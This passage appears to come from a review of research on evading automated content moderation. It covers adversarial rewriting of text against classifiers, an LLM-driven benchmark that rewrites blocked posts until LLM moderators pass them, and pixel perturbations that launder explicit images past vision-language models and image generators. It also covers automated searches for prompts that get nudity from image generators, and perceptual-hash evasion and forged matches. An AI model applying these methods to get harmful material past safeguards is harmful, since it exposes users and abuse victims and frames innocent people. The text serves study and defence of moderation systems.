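|---|---|---|---|---|
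| Propaganda sentences | 24 words | 34.6% | 56.3% | 38.7% |
| Claims with evidence | 41 words | 30.9% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Rumour threads | 320 words | 5.3% | 17.1% | 14.2% |
| Partisan news articles | 709 words | 0% | 30.0% | 18.5% |

The result was zero because BERT-ATTACK begins by removing words one at a time to find which matter most, so on a 700-word article it runs out of attempts before it has changed anything. A limit on attempts is therefore a real defence against this kind of search, but a much weaker one against rephrasing, which can change many words at once. Given 250 attempts per text, a method designed for unlimited attempts overtook TREPAT. An attacker with five accounts could make that many attempts in a day by posting 50 times from each.

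Some of the direct version's successes probably changed the meaning. On propaganda sentences, its rewrites scored 0.54 on an automatic measure of similarity to the original, compared with 0.71 for the small edits. Two linguists compared TREPAT's output with that of the best older method. When they had a preference, they chose TREPAT as better at preserving meaning in 64% to 75% of cases. They judged only which rewrite was closer to the original, so both could still have changed the meaning too much. The language models also tended to replace crude wording with euphemisms, which could spoil a message that was meant to be crude.

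Unlike an ordinary user, TREPAT receives the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, for example that an article is "27% credible", so it can detect whether an edit helped even if the article is still blocked. Przybyła and colleagues gave it this access partly so that platforms could use the tool to test their own classifiers but attackers could not use it directly. A platform that shows users a score gives up this protection. Perspective's designers intended publishers to be able to show commenters a toxicity rating as they typed. This may persuade an angry commenter to calm down, but it also shows an attacker which words to change.

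Classifiers built on language models with two billion and seven billion parameters were not consistently harder to fool than the much smaller BERT.

The other common defence is adversarial training, in which developers add successful attacks to the training data with the correct labels. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) compared retraining with a less familiar repair, switching off the parts of the model that attacks exploit. Their white-box attacks on BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, substituted words and succeeded on 33% to 69% of texts. They then searched for the attention heads (small components that relate tokens to one another) that the attacks exploited. Switching off a single head restored up to 70 percentage points of accuracy on the attacked texts.

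According to the paper's summary, switching off this head lowers ordinary accuracy by no more than 0.6 points, but on a test set with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, accuracy fell from 79.9% to 68.3%. The 70-point gain came from data in which only 583 of 7,400 comments were toxic. The attack succeeded on 2,415 comments, so at least 1,832 of its successes involved harmless comments that the model wrongly flagged. Disabling a component that detects toxicity would naturally correct those mistakes, but it might do nothing to stop abuse from getting through. On a second dataset, about half of it toxic, switching off a single head restored only about 24 points in these models, and retraining on additional examples worked better.

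### Coded vocabulary

A group of friends might agree to say "gardening" when they mean a surprise party. Their messages about gardening look ordinary, with correct spelling and a normal layout. The classifier has the full text, but the secret meaning comes from an earlier conversation that it was not given.

Communities build such vocabularies by agreement or habit. The emoji code that pro-IS outlets gave their followers is deliberate. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) describes how Chinese activists replace censored words with homophones to avoid keyword matching. An outsider who knows the language can partly read a homophone, but not an arbitrary code word.

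Normalisation and rendering can't help when a group uses an ordinary word as an arbitrary code, because there are no altered characters to restore. The platform has to learn what the word means from user reports, specialist staff or the words that appear around it in other posts. It then has to retrain its classifier or update the policy that a language-model moderator reads. By then the group may have switched to another word. The new rule will also flag harmless posts, because most people who write about gardening mean it literally. A moderator that considers the author, the audience and the earlier messages will make fewer of these mistakes than one that sees a single post.

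A group can't use coded messages to recruit or sell to strangers who don't understand the code. If the group publishes the key, moderators can read the messages too.

### When attackers revise after each refusal

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, August 2026), a study from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, measured how much difference it makes when users revise blocked posts and try again. A fixed test cannot show this because it gives each system the same list of posts only once.

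The researchers started with 5,002 real posts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms, all of which had evaded moderation until users reported them. The posts fall into five categories: advertising that diverts customers elsewhere, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam. Professional moderators explained what each post really meant and how its author had disguised it. The researchers then grouped posts with similar intentions and disguises into 229 clusters.

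For each cluster, a language model rewrites posts using a strategy and submits the results to the moderator under test. A second step checks whether the harmful intention is still recognisable. A third step identifies whether a rewrite failed because the moderator caught it or because the disguise made it unreadable, then proposes a better strategy. The system keeps the new strategy only if it does better on the cluster, and repeats the cycle for twelve rounds.

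On the fixed test, seven leading language models missed an average of 38.4% of the original posts. After twelve rounds of rewriting, 80.3% of the posts passed and, according to the checking model, still conveyed the harmful intention. GPT-5.5 had the lowest miss rate on the fixed test, at 31.7%, but missed 73.1% after the rewriting, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a ranking based on the fixed test would have exaggerated its lead. Abuse was the hardest category to disguise, with a success rate of 62.5%, compared with 91.7% for pornography.

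Neither average measures how much harmful material these models would miss on a real platform. The original posts had all escaped moderation before, so they were unusually difficult. The researchers also instructed the moderators to avoid blocking too much; for advertising, this meant letting a post through when the evidence was insufficient. These instructions were the same before and after rewriting, so they cannot explain the 42-point rise, though a stricter policy might have lowered both figures. Jian and colleagues did not test harmless posts, so a moderator that blocked everything would get a perfect result on their benchmark.

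The simulated attacker also had more information than a real one, since it received the moderator's reasons for each decision, while most users get a short notice at best. Its success depended heavily on the model doing the rewriting. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator, the DeepSeek model that the researchers usually used for rewriting had a success rate of 73.0%. A smaller model, Qwen3-32B, reached 39.9%, hardly more than the 37.1% that Gemini missed without any rewriting. GPT-5.5 reached 12.3%, mainly because it refused, toned down or added warnings to most of the requests. An attacker therefore needs a capable model that will comply with such requests, and such models are available to download.

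The checking model made mistakes about which posts people could understand, mostly by rejecting readable ones. People reviewed 438 rewritten posts that had passed moderation and found the harmful intention in 84% of those the model had counted as readable and 77% of those it had rejected. If only 84% of the successes behind the 80.3% figure were genuine, about 67% of posts would still have passed moderation with their harmful intention readable, even without adding back any the model wrongly rejected.

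Successful rewrites often worked on other systems too. When the researchers took posts written to evade one of three leading moderators and submitted them unchanged to another, between 49% and 55% got through. Comiter's worry about shared models therefore seems to apply, in weaker form, to models from competing companies. An attacker could practise on one service and then post on another, which would have no record of the failed attempts.

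Ordinary retraining did little to help. The researchers trained three smaller models on 5,000 labelled posts from a real moderation platform. One model's miss rate on revised attacks fell from 92.2% to 89.1%, while the other two got slightly worse. The training posts came from a fixed collection, so this result is weak evidence of what training on the revised attacks would do.

Limiting retries looks more promising, although the benchmark did not test it. A cluster contains about 22 posts on average, so twelve rounds involve at least 260 submissions, which would take one account several days under the limits that Przybyła and colleagues assumed. But the success rate rose fastest in the early rounds, and an attacker who finds a working strategy can apply it to new posts without repeating the search. A limit on each account would slow the search, but people who share what they learn could divide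 the work.

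## Evading image classifiers

An image classifier works from pixels, so people who want to get a picture past it have to change those. Each pixel is three numbers, for its amounts of red, green and blue, so a small picture of 200 by 200 pixels is a list of 120,000 numbers. The classifier's first layers respond to simple features such as edges and patches of colour. Later layers combine these into shapes and objects, and the last layer scores the picture for each category the service covers, such as nudity or violence. The platform then applies its threshold to the scores.

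Many newer systems work in two stages. First, a vision encoder turns the picture into a shorter list of numbers, called an embedding, so that pictures of similar things get similar embeddings. Then a small classifier can score the embedding, or a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts pictures) can use it to answer questions such as whether the picture breaks a policy. The second stage cannot recover anything the encoder left out of the embedding.

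### Calculated changes and ordinary edits

The simplified text classifier described earlier, which converts a total into a score between 0 and 1, also works for pictures. Suppose each of a picture's 120,000 numbers raises or lowers the total by 0.00002 for every step it moves on a scale from 0 to 255. A picture with a total of 1 scores 0.73. An attacker who knows whether each number raises or lowers the total can move each one a single step in the direction that lowers it, and no viewer would notice. The total falls by 120,000 × 0.00002, or 2.4, and the score drops to 0.20. If the attacker moves each number up or down at random instead, the changes mostly cancel. The total typically shifts by about √120,000 × 0.00002, or 0.007, and the score barely changes.

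Researchers call a change to an image that is calculated to fool a classifier an optimised perturbation. Calculating it requires the gradients of the target model or a similar one. Ordinary edits such as blurring, speckling or recolouring need no calculation, but they have to be much stronger, so people can see them. An uploader can also make a picture that looks innocent in every detail and has a prohibited meaning only when seen from a distance or read with its caption.

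### What real advertisers did

The most detailed field evidence, *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019), is now old. The researchers collected about 4.04 million images from popular posts on Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, two Chinese platforms that ban explicit content, to look for pornographic advertisements altered to evade filters. Their tool kept images containing text or a QR code, because an advertisement has to tell customers where to go. It then located each person in the image and scored that region separately, on the theory that advertisers who disguised the whole image would lose their audience.

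The tool found 4,353 such images, about one in 930. Roughly half had added noise and about a third had something covering part of the picture. Others were blurred, rotated or recoloured, and many combined several of these edits. Yuan and colleagues also searched for images with nearly invisible changes that got past all four detectors they used, and found none. To check that the tool had not missed any, they made 200 optimised examples, and the tool caught 196. They concluded that the advertisers were probably using a fixed set of edits rather than gradients, which fits what Apruzzese and colleagues later found among phishing sites.

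The four detectors together missed 35.6% of the advertisements, and the best single detector caught only 39.7%. These figures exaggerate how well the edits worked, because the study excluded any edited image that all four detectors caught.

The largest campaign ran for three months in 2018 and involved 1,314 accounts and 1,325 images, of which 1,238 were versions of a single picture. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had closed most of the accounts in the study that were on its platform. Yuan and colleagues thought the problem was more common in China than elsewhere because the rules there are stricter, but they had no data from other countries. Later field evidence is more scattered. The IS supporters who blurred their group's logos on Facebook used the same kind of visible edit and were still doing so in 2026.

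### Do ordinary edits still work?

Cloud companies offer image moderation to websites that cannot build their own. *Adversarial Examples versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) noted that little research existed on attacks against such services. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) used about 600,000 queries to test Amazon Rekognition, Google Cloud SafeSearch and OpenAI's omni-moderation. OpenAI says its service is based on GPT-4o and free to use, which makes it attractive to small sites with no other defence.

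The researchers used seven edits that required no knowledge of the services. Three were fixed colour changes, which removed the colour, inverted it or swapped the colour channels. The other four were two kinds of blur and two kinds of random noise, all of adjustable strength. The researchers compared the providers by applying these edits to the same 1,000 pornographic images.

The researchers counted only images that a service had flagged before the edit, as is usual for attack success rates. They relied on each service's own decisions because the services have different policies, and the labels in research collections do not match any of them exactly. In a second collection, OpenAI's service flagged only 704 of 3,010 unedited images. Some images in that collection were considered safe by the collection's annotators, so counting the other 2,306 as successes would have made the results meaningless.

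The adjustable edits raised a different problem, because enough noise will turn any picture into static. Alecci and colleagues therefore set a minimum similarity between the edited picture and the original. They measured similarity with a standard formula that compares the structure of two pictures at several scales and gives 1 if they are identical. For each image, they used the strongest version of the edit that stayed above the minimum. Without this limit, one kind of noise eventually changed OpenAI's decision on 99.56% of the flagged images. With a minimum similarity of 0.6, it changed the decision on 30.37%.

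| Service | Flagged before editing, out of 1,000 | Passed after a fixed colour change | Passed after the same kind of noise, minimum similarity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | 962 | 1.77% to 43.97% | 45.53% |
| Google Cloud SafeSearch | 985 | 0.81% to 6.29% | 31.68% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 912 | 1.32% to 8.11% | 30.37% |

The lowest colour result, 0.81%, amounts to eight images. The highest amounts to about 423, and if the 38 images that Amazon's service missed from the start still passed, about 461 of the 1,000 would have got through. The same colour change was the most effective against each of the three services.

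The ranking of the services depends partly on how the researchers converted each service's output into a yes or no. They counted any warning label from Amazon as a flag, but for Google they required one of the top two levels on a five-level scale. A site could set a lower threshold for Google, which would presumably catch more edited pictures but also produce more false positives. Google's service did better than OpenAI's on every colour change, despite OpenAI's newer design. Amazon and Google disclose too little about their models to tell whether design explains the difference.

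OpenAI's service was much easier to evade on a mixture of sexual, violent and self-harm images than on the pornography. The fixed colour changes worked 16% to 35% of the time, most often on self-harm images. The service had flagged fewer than a quarter of the mixed collection, so many of those flags may have been borderline decisions that a small change could reverse. It had flagged more than 90% of the pornography, probably by a wider margin.

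Alecci and colleagues used a formula to judge whether an edited picture was still similar enough to the original, and they report no test with human viewers. They set no similarity limit for colour changes, though a person can usually recognise a picture in the wrong colours. On a platform, users might notice an oddly coloured or speckled picture and report it.

### Pictures with a second meaning

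A filter that scores a picture and its accompanying words separately will miss an insult that depends on the combination. For example, a photograph of an empty concert hall and the sentence "Here are all your fans" are each harmless alone but insulting together.

Alecci and colleagues tested their edits on 11,605 memes from a collection designed around this problem. OpenAI's service flagged 1,337 of the originals, and the colour changes got between 14% and 21% of those past the filter. But this is weak evidence about hateful memes. According to OpenAI's documentation, the service checks pictures for sexual content, violence and self-harm, but checks only text for hate and harassment. The researchers submitted each meme as a picture, so the flags must have been for something other than hate. The 10,268 memes that passed unedited may include many hateful ones that the service was not designed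 to catch.

Image generators can now make optical illusions in which the buildings or trees of an ordinary scene form a word or symbol, which becomes clearer when the viewer steps back or shrinks the picture. People have used these illusions to spread antisemitic and neo-Nazi symbols. For *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined 62 slurs and hate symbols with 30 scenes to make 1,860 pictures. Three team members checked each picture and found the hidden message in 1,571. They spotted 1,031 immediately and the other 540 only after blurring or shrinking the picture. They knew which messages to look for, so an ordinary user scrolling past would probably notice fewer.

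The best of six moderation classifiers flagged 20.9% of the hidden slurs and 24.5% of the hidden symbols. The best of nine vision-language models detected 10.2% and 9.0%. Several classifiers also missed the same messages when they were shown openly. Google's SafeSearch flagged none of 23 openly displayed slurs and 15% of 39 symbols, and OpenAI's service flagged almost nothing, so their detection rates had little room to fall when the messages were hidden. The disguise made a clear difference for some of the others. The best classifier, a research model called Q16, flagged 70% of the slurs and 85% of the symbols in plain view. One of Microsoft's services flagged 44% of the openly displayed symbols but only 0.2% of the hidden ones.

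The evidence from the vision-language models is stronger. GPT-4o recognised every openly displayed message as hateful, but only 2% to 3% of the hidden ones. Telling models to look for concealed patterns did not solve the problem. When the researchers hid plain digits in pictures, no model identified more than 10% of them, so the failure had little to do with how the models judge what is hateful.

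Qu and colleagues traced the failure to the encoder, which gave two pictures of the same forest similar embeddings whatever word the trees formed. Developers train such encoders by matching pictures to captions, and a caption usually mentions the trees rather than the word they form. The study tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

A platform can imitate the view from farther away by blurring a picture and then increasing its contrast. This raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to 82%. The figures cover only hateful pictures, so they do not show how many harmless ones the models would flag after the same treatment. Blurring is also one of the edits that helped pornography get past the commercial services, so a platform would have to score the original picture as well as the blurred one.

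The researchers also trained a detector for hateful illusions, which was right 93.8% of the time on a test set that was about half hateful. Its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless illusions. If it wrongly flagged the same share of all harmless uploads, and one upload in 1,000 were a hateful illusion, only about one flag in 75 would be correct. Ordinary photographs might cause fewer false alarms, since the harmless test pictures were all illusions.

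### When a platform trusts a general model's approval

Some platforms ask a general-purpose model whether a picture is acceptable, or let a chatbot edit any picture it does not refuse. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered a picture so that its embedding resembled that of a second picture, though it still looked like the original to people. The model's answer would be reasonable for the second picture, but the platform or its users apply it to the first. The researchers call this "AI authority laundering" because the attacker's material gains the credibility of the model that approved it.

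The researchers had no access to the internals of the commercial models. They calculated the changes on encoders that anyone can download and relied on the commercial models to make the same mistake. The method is about ten years old. The researchers did use gradients against commercial systems, but they describe attackers doing so as something that may happen in future.

The researchers tested moderation systems with ten explicit photographs. Two commercial nudity detectors flagged all ten with average confidence above 98%, and three image generators, from OpenAI, Google and xAI, refused to turn any of them into a cartoon. The researchers then made 100 altered versions whose embeddings resembled those of children's toys. Both detectors classified all 100 as neutral, with average confidence above 90%. The generators accepted 70% to 100% of requests to turn them into cartoons, depending on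 the generator and the type of toy. When asked whether one altered picture was suitable for social media, ChatGPT approved it and said it had "high engagement potential", though the paper gives this as an example, not as a success rate.

The cartoons still showed nudity, although a generator that processed the picture as a toy throughout should have drawn a toy. Zhang and colleagues think that the decision to accept a request depends on the embedding, while the part that draws the new picture uses the visible content of the submitted one, so the attack would change the decision but not the output. They found the same pattern with two other rules. Google's generator refused to edit photographs of ten public figures but accepted 86% of the altered versions. xAI's generator removed clothing from pictures of men but refused to do so for women. After the pictures of women were altered, it accepted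 81% of them.

Training a model to follow its policy more strictly would not help, because the model was already applying the policy, but to the wrong subject. Adding more AI checks may help less than a platform would expect, because two detectors and three generators from different companies were vulnerable to the same pictures. If a model described a picture before judging it, a reviewer could at least catch obvious mistakes, such as an explicit photograph described as a teddy bear, but only by looking at both the picture and the description.

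The same technique made models call real photographs fake. Six models shown altered pictures of eight well-known historical events called them fabricated in 37.5% to 100% of their answers. A platform that used such answers to label or remove news photographs could suppress accurate ones.

The attack worked poorly on pictures with prominent text unless the changes were much stronger, and even weak changes can leave visible traces at high resolution. The researchers picked the pictures by hand, and ten explicit photographs are a small sample. But they made little effort to hide the changes, and an attacker could test pictures through a private account before posting them. The researchers reported the problem to xAI in February 2026, offered to wait two months before publishing, and received no reply.

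### Filters around image generators

An image generator can make prohibited material that no platform has encountered before, so its operator tries to block that material before it reaches the user. One filter can check the user's request and another can check the finished picture. The picture filter has the same weaknesses as any image classifier. The safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion, a freely available generator, blocked only 3% of the pictures that Qu and colleagues made for their study of illusions.

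For the September preprint *RISE* (2026), the security company White Circle used freely available models to automate the search for requests that would make commercial image generators from OpenAI and Google produce nudity. About 13% of attempts succeeded, according to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. It is unclear what that percentage covers. EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests* gives 13.3% for DALL·E 3 alone, an older OpenAI model, and between 3.3% and 20.7% for four newer ones. On those figures, the simple average for the three models in the original test would be about 9%. An attempt counted as successful if at least one of three pictures broke the nudity rules, so the share of individual pictures that broke them could be lower.

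White Circle later tested two newer generators and found both clearly easier to get past than their predecessors. EURweb reports that the success rate more than doubled for each company. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* says the newer model keeps the earlier safeguards and adds to them, so OpenAI does not appear to have deliberately loosened them. White Circle suggests that more capable models may follow unusual instructions better, or that the companies prioritized new features over safety, but it has not shown that either is the cause. White Circle works in AI security and is calling for compulsory outside testing, so it has an interest in the result. It plans to release its code, which would let others check the figures. Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer questions from Ars Technica.

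Operators can block a prompt once they learn of it, but small variations may still work. In May 2026, another security company, Mindgard, told OpenAI that a slightly modified version of a popular prompt made ChatGPT produce violent and sexualised pictures. OpenAI added protections after the BBC contacted it, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images*. Mindgard's researchers said further small changes still produced such images.

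Many people who want prohibited pictures have no filter to evade. The European nonprofit AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image-editing models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by directly asking each to undress a woman in a photograph. Seven complied, according to IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*. The group also set up image-editing pages that recorded requests but produced no images. In a week, the pages received more than 1,000 requests, about 60% of which were attempts to undress someone.

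## Matching uploads against known prohibited files

A platform can compare an upload's code with those of known prohibited files, so it doesn't have to judge each copy separately. Platforms rely on this method most for child sexual abuse material, some of which has circulated for decades. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), whose list TikTok uses, added 317,101 images and videos to the list in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Platforms receive only the codes, so fewer people have to look at the abuse to block it, according to the IWF's *All-time hash data*.

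### From picture to code

A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short code, but changing a single pixel produces an unrelated code. It can therefore find only exact copies, and it misses the many copies that phones and messaging services have resized or compressed. A perceptual hash gives similar-looking pictures similar codes, which lets a platform search for close matches.

The software usually shrinks the picture to a standard size first, and sometimes discards the colour. It then computes the code. A toy version might reduce the picture to 16 grey squares and write 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each of the others, giving a 16-bit code. The software then measures the distance between this code and each code on the list, here by counting the positions where they differ, and applies a threshold, which in matching is a maximum distance. With a threshold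 of 2, the upload matches any listed picture whose code differs from its own in at most two positions.

A compressed copy's code might differ from the original's in one bit. If each bit were a coin toss, the codes of two unrelated pictures would differ in about eight bits on average, but some would be closer by chance. Of the 65,536 possible codes, 137 lie within a distance of 2 from any given code, so an unrelated picture has about a 0.2% chance of matching one particular listed picture at that threshold. Against a list of 1,000 pictures, its chance of matching at least one is about 88%. A threshold of 0 would cut that to about 1.5% but would also miss the compressed copy. Real systems use much longer codes, which make chance matches far rarer, but they face the same trade-off.

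Matching misses new material, but unlike a classifier it requires no judgement about nudity, age or intent. It also ignores context, so a news report and a piece of propaganda that include the same listed clip can both match.

Much of the research concerns three systems. Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009. It produces a 1,152-bit code, and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) uses it as its main tool for detecting abuse images. Facebook released PDQ, which produces a 256-bit code, in 2019 and published its source code. Apple's NeuralHash, introduced in 2021, uses a neural network to extract a picture's features and reduces them to a 96-bit code.

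### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. Facebook said the original video had about 4,000 views before it was removed, and that the first user report arrived 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. By then people had begun to copy it. In the first 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies, blocking more than 1.2 million of them at upload.

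About 80% of the copies that Facebook found never appeared on the site, but up to 300,000 did, at least briefly. The share that got through must have been higher if Facebook missed any copies. The company counted more than 800 visually distinct versions. Some people had edited the video to defeat the matching, while others had filmed a screen or shared a clip from a broadcast. Facebook added versions to its list as it found them and started to match the sound as well as the picture. Matching stopped most of the copies, whose volume no team of reviewers could have handled, but it worked less well on versions that nobody had listed yet.

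A missed copy does most harm to the people it shows. A child in an abuse image is exposed again with every new upload. A false match harms the person who uploaded an innocent picture. The platform may suspend their account, and American companies must report apparent child abuse material to NCMEC, which passes reports on to the police. A false entry in a shared list could cause the same harm to users of every platform that relies on the list.

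### Altered files and forged matches

In March, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) showed in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* that someone who knows how PhotoDNA works can deliberately cause both kinds of failure. They could stop a picture from matching without visibly changing it, and could give an innocent picture the same code as an unrelated one. The attacks had success rates at or near 100% and took seconds or minutes on a laptop. Earlier attacks had needed hours on parallel machines and had produced only near-collisions, in which the codes are similar but not identical. CyberInsider reports that Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the new attacks work on the version now in use.

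Microsoft has never published PhotoDNA's design, so attackers used to have to experiment. An attacker who knows the design can test a file on his own computer and upload it only when it is ready. Limits on repeated attempts would slow down someone rewriting text posts, but they are little use if the platform receives only one attempt. Nobody knows how often offenders do this, because successful evasions usually go unnoticed.

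To frame someone, an attacker also needs a code that is on the list. Platforms keep these lists confidential, but Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) noted in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* that someone who already has known abuse material could compute the codes from it. By altering 10,000 test pictures, they made NeuralHash match about 90% of them to a stand-in list made from photographs of dogs. Most of the altered pictures had patches of colour, which were sometimes conspicuous.

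Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) argued in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* that critics had given attackers too many attempts and let them distort pictures too much. With realistic limits, they said, PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash all resist black-box attacks. In their tests, an attacker allowed up to 5,000 queries per picture never forged a match, and evaded PDQ at most 1% of the time and NeuralHash at most 28%. But the most effective method evaded PhotoDNA on 92 of 100 pictures, which makes it hard to call PhotoDNA robust. An added defence, which randomly flips some of the bits in the code, cut that rate to 27%.

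Madden and colleagues left out white-box attacks because the companies kept the details of their algorithms secret. That was reasonable in 2024, but PhotoDNA's details are no longer secret because of later work by Deryck and colleagues.

Platforms could accept more distant matches, but they would then wrongly flag many more innocent pictures. In *Deep perceptual hashing is not robust to adversarial detection avoidance attacks*, Wong, Jain and colleagues (2022) tested a neural-network hash that had won a Facebook competition for recognising edited copies, using three thresholds. Against a database of a million pictures, the strictest would wrongly flag 1% of innocent pictures and the loosest 20%. The attack succeeded on all 100 test pictures, though the looser thresholds forced it to make larger changes. WhatsApp users were sending 4.5 billion images a day in 2017, so even the 1% rate would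 have meant almost 45 million false flags daily.

### Innocent pictures that match by chance

Unaltered pictures can also match by accident. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, looked for such matches among 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces and the same number of pictures without people.

NeuralHash has 2⁹⁶ possible codes. If it spread pictures evenly over them, the first accidental collision should come after about 2⁴⁸ pictures, or 281 trillion. The number is far smaller than 2⁹⁶ because each new picture can collide with any earlier one, so the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pictures. Among the faces, the first collision came after only about 2¹⁶ pictures, or 65,536. The number of pairs among them is

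65,536 × 65,535 ÷ 2 ≈ 2.1 billion

An ideal 96-bit code would have about a 1 in 37 quintillion chance of producing any collision among that many pairs.

NeuralHash did so much worse because portraits resemble one another. Many of the 96 bits had the same value for most faces, and many pairs of bits were correlated, so the code distinguished faces about as well as 31 independent bits would. Heavy blurring made the portraits even more alike, and the first collision then came after about 3,100 pictures.

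The full set of faces contains about 20.5 billion pairs. For PhotoDNA, the researchers looked for codes close enough to count as a match. Microsoft does not disclose its threshold, so they used two from earlier research, which had reported no false matches at distances below 200.

| | False matches found | Pairs per false match | Similar pictures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, identical codes only | 12 | 1.7 billion | 64.7% |
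| PhotoDNA, threshold 150 | 1 | 20.5 billion | 24.1% |
| PhotoDNA, threshold 175 | 32 | 640 million | 17.8% |

The last column probably overstates how many real copies these systems would miss. The researchers expected matches between some separate photographs of a person in nearly the same pose, which a tool for finding copies could reasonably treat as different. Apple's design also seems to accept near matches, which would reduce NeuralHash's misses but add false matches.

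### Where "1 in 50 billion" comes from

In 2023 the European Commission reported that more than 150 organisations used PhotoDNA and put its false-positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion, "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the rate to a 2019 report by Farid, which does not explain where the figure came from. The same figure appears in requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid drew up in 2008, before PhotoDNA's release, so it may have started as a target.

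If the 50 billion refers to pairs of pictures, the result at the stricter threshold does not refute the claim. Even at a true rate of 1 in 50 billion, a test of 20.5 billion pairs would produce at least one false match about a third of the time. The 32 matches at the looser threshold are much harder to explain, since that rate would produce fewer than one on average.

However, the 2008 requirement refers to misclassified images, and a platform compares each image with a whole list. The researchers' estimates imply that, when checked against a million other faces, about one in 20,000 face photographs would produce a false match at the stricter threshold and one in 600 at the looser one. On that reading, the claimed rate is too low by a factor of millions.

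Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that at the looser threshold, 16.1% of pictures in a set of 100 million would falsely match another. This estimate compares every picture in the set with every other, but a platform compares uploads only with its list of prohibited files. A user's portrait would have a 16.1% chance of a false match only if that list contained 100 million similar portraits.

Neither system produced a false match among the pictures without people, so the face results should not be applied to holiday landscapes or screenshots. The face pictures were mostly frontal portraits of celebrities with little background, and more than 70% of the people in them were white. Abuse images often include faces but vary much more. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations that hold such material to help with tests on it, but had received no positive response when they submitted the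 paper. The false-positive rate on real lists is therefore unknown, except perhaps to those organisations.

### How companies and child-protection bodies have replied

Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results and was looking for solutions. Microsoft entered discussions with the researchers, who say their PhotoDNA results hold for the version now in use. In a separate report on how to authenticate media, Microsoft lists collisions among the weaknesses of digital fingerprints, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*.

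Dan Sexton, the IWF's chief technology officer, defended the technology in June in *Separating fact from fiction* (Sexton, 2026). He compares detection to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, in which each layer covers holes in the others. He also wants human oversight and a way for people to challenge false matches. He oversimplifies when he writes that if two signatures match, the underlying files match. This is true for practical purposes of the cryptographic hashes he is describing at that point, but not of PhotoDNA, which he goes on to defend.

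He is more convincing on offenders who don't try to disguise their files. Antena 3's *UE a lăsat să expire legea care permitea scanarea pentru abuzuri sexuale*, which relays a Guardian story, reports that legal permission for companies to scan private messages in the EU lapsed for a time in 2021, and that reports to NCMEC from EU accounts fell by 58% over 18 weeks. The scanning must have been catching many people who had not evaded it, although some of the lost reports may have come from tools other than hash matching, and a fall in reports does not measure a change in abuse. IWF's *Child Sexual Abuse Material Online* adds that blocking reduces circulation even if some offenders move elsewhere. Matching could also catch undisguised terrorist files, such as the official material that McCafferty found 158 pro-IS accounts posting.

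Human review corrects a false match if the reviewer looks at the picture before anyone acts on the match, but the workload is large. In 2025, NCMEC received 21.3 million reports containing more than 61.8 million files. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite Meta's 2024 false-positive rate, 0.12% after appeals, as consistent with their estimates. The comparison is doubtful because the rate may leave out people who never appealed, and it is probably a share of flagged files rather than of all uploads. They argue more convincingly that users may lose access to their accounts and data while they wait for a decision.

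### Scanning on users' devices

End-to-end encryption prevents a messaging service from reading messages on its servers. With client-side scanning, the phone checks pictures before encrypting them. In August 2021, Apple announced a related system that would have used NeuralHash to check photographs being uploaded to iCloud. Apple withdrew the plan after heavy criticism, but NeuralHash is still on its devices, for a purpose Apple has not disclosed.

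Apple's system would have required as many as 30 matches before it raised an alert, according to The Verge's *Researchers produce collision in Apple’s child-abuse hashing system*. Apple put the chance of wrongly identifying any given account at less than one in a trillion per year. Requiring many matches greatly reduces accidental alerts. If a user has 10,000 photographs and each has an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of a false match, the user would have 0.5 false matches on average, and 30 would be practically impossible. But photographs in one person's library are not independent, and a burst of nearly identical portraits could all falsely match the same listed face.

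Requiring multiple matches is also less useful against an attacker, who can forge as many as he needs. The Verge wrote that such an attack would take extraordinary effort, because he would have to get more than 30 forged pictures onto the victim's phone. It added that Apple and NCMEC would then easily recognise the matches as false. They probably would if the pictures showed dogs, but ambiguous pictures would be harder to dismiss, and a reviewer would have to look at someone's private photographs to clear them.

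Moving the check onto phones gives an attacker the software to study and unlimited private attempts without risking an account. Some designs also require the list of codes for prohibited files to be on the phone. Deryck and colleagues showed that an attacker can recover the rough shapes of a picture from its PhotoDNA code, so a list on every phone could reveal something about the abuse images. Apple planned to store its list only in encrypted form, which would make such recovery harder. Struppek and colleagues worry that a government could add codes for political images and use the matches to find its critics.

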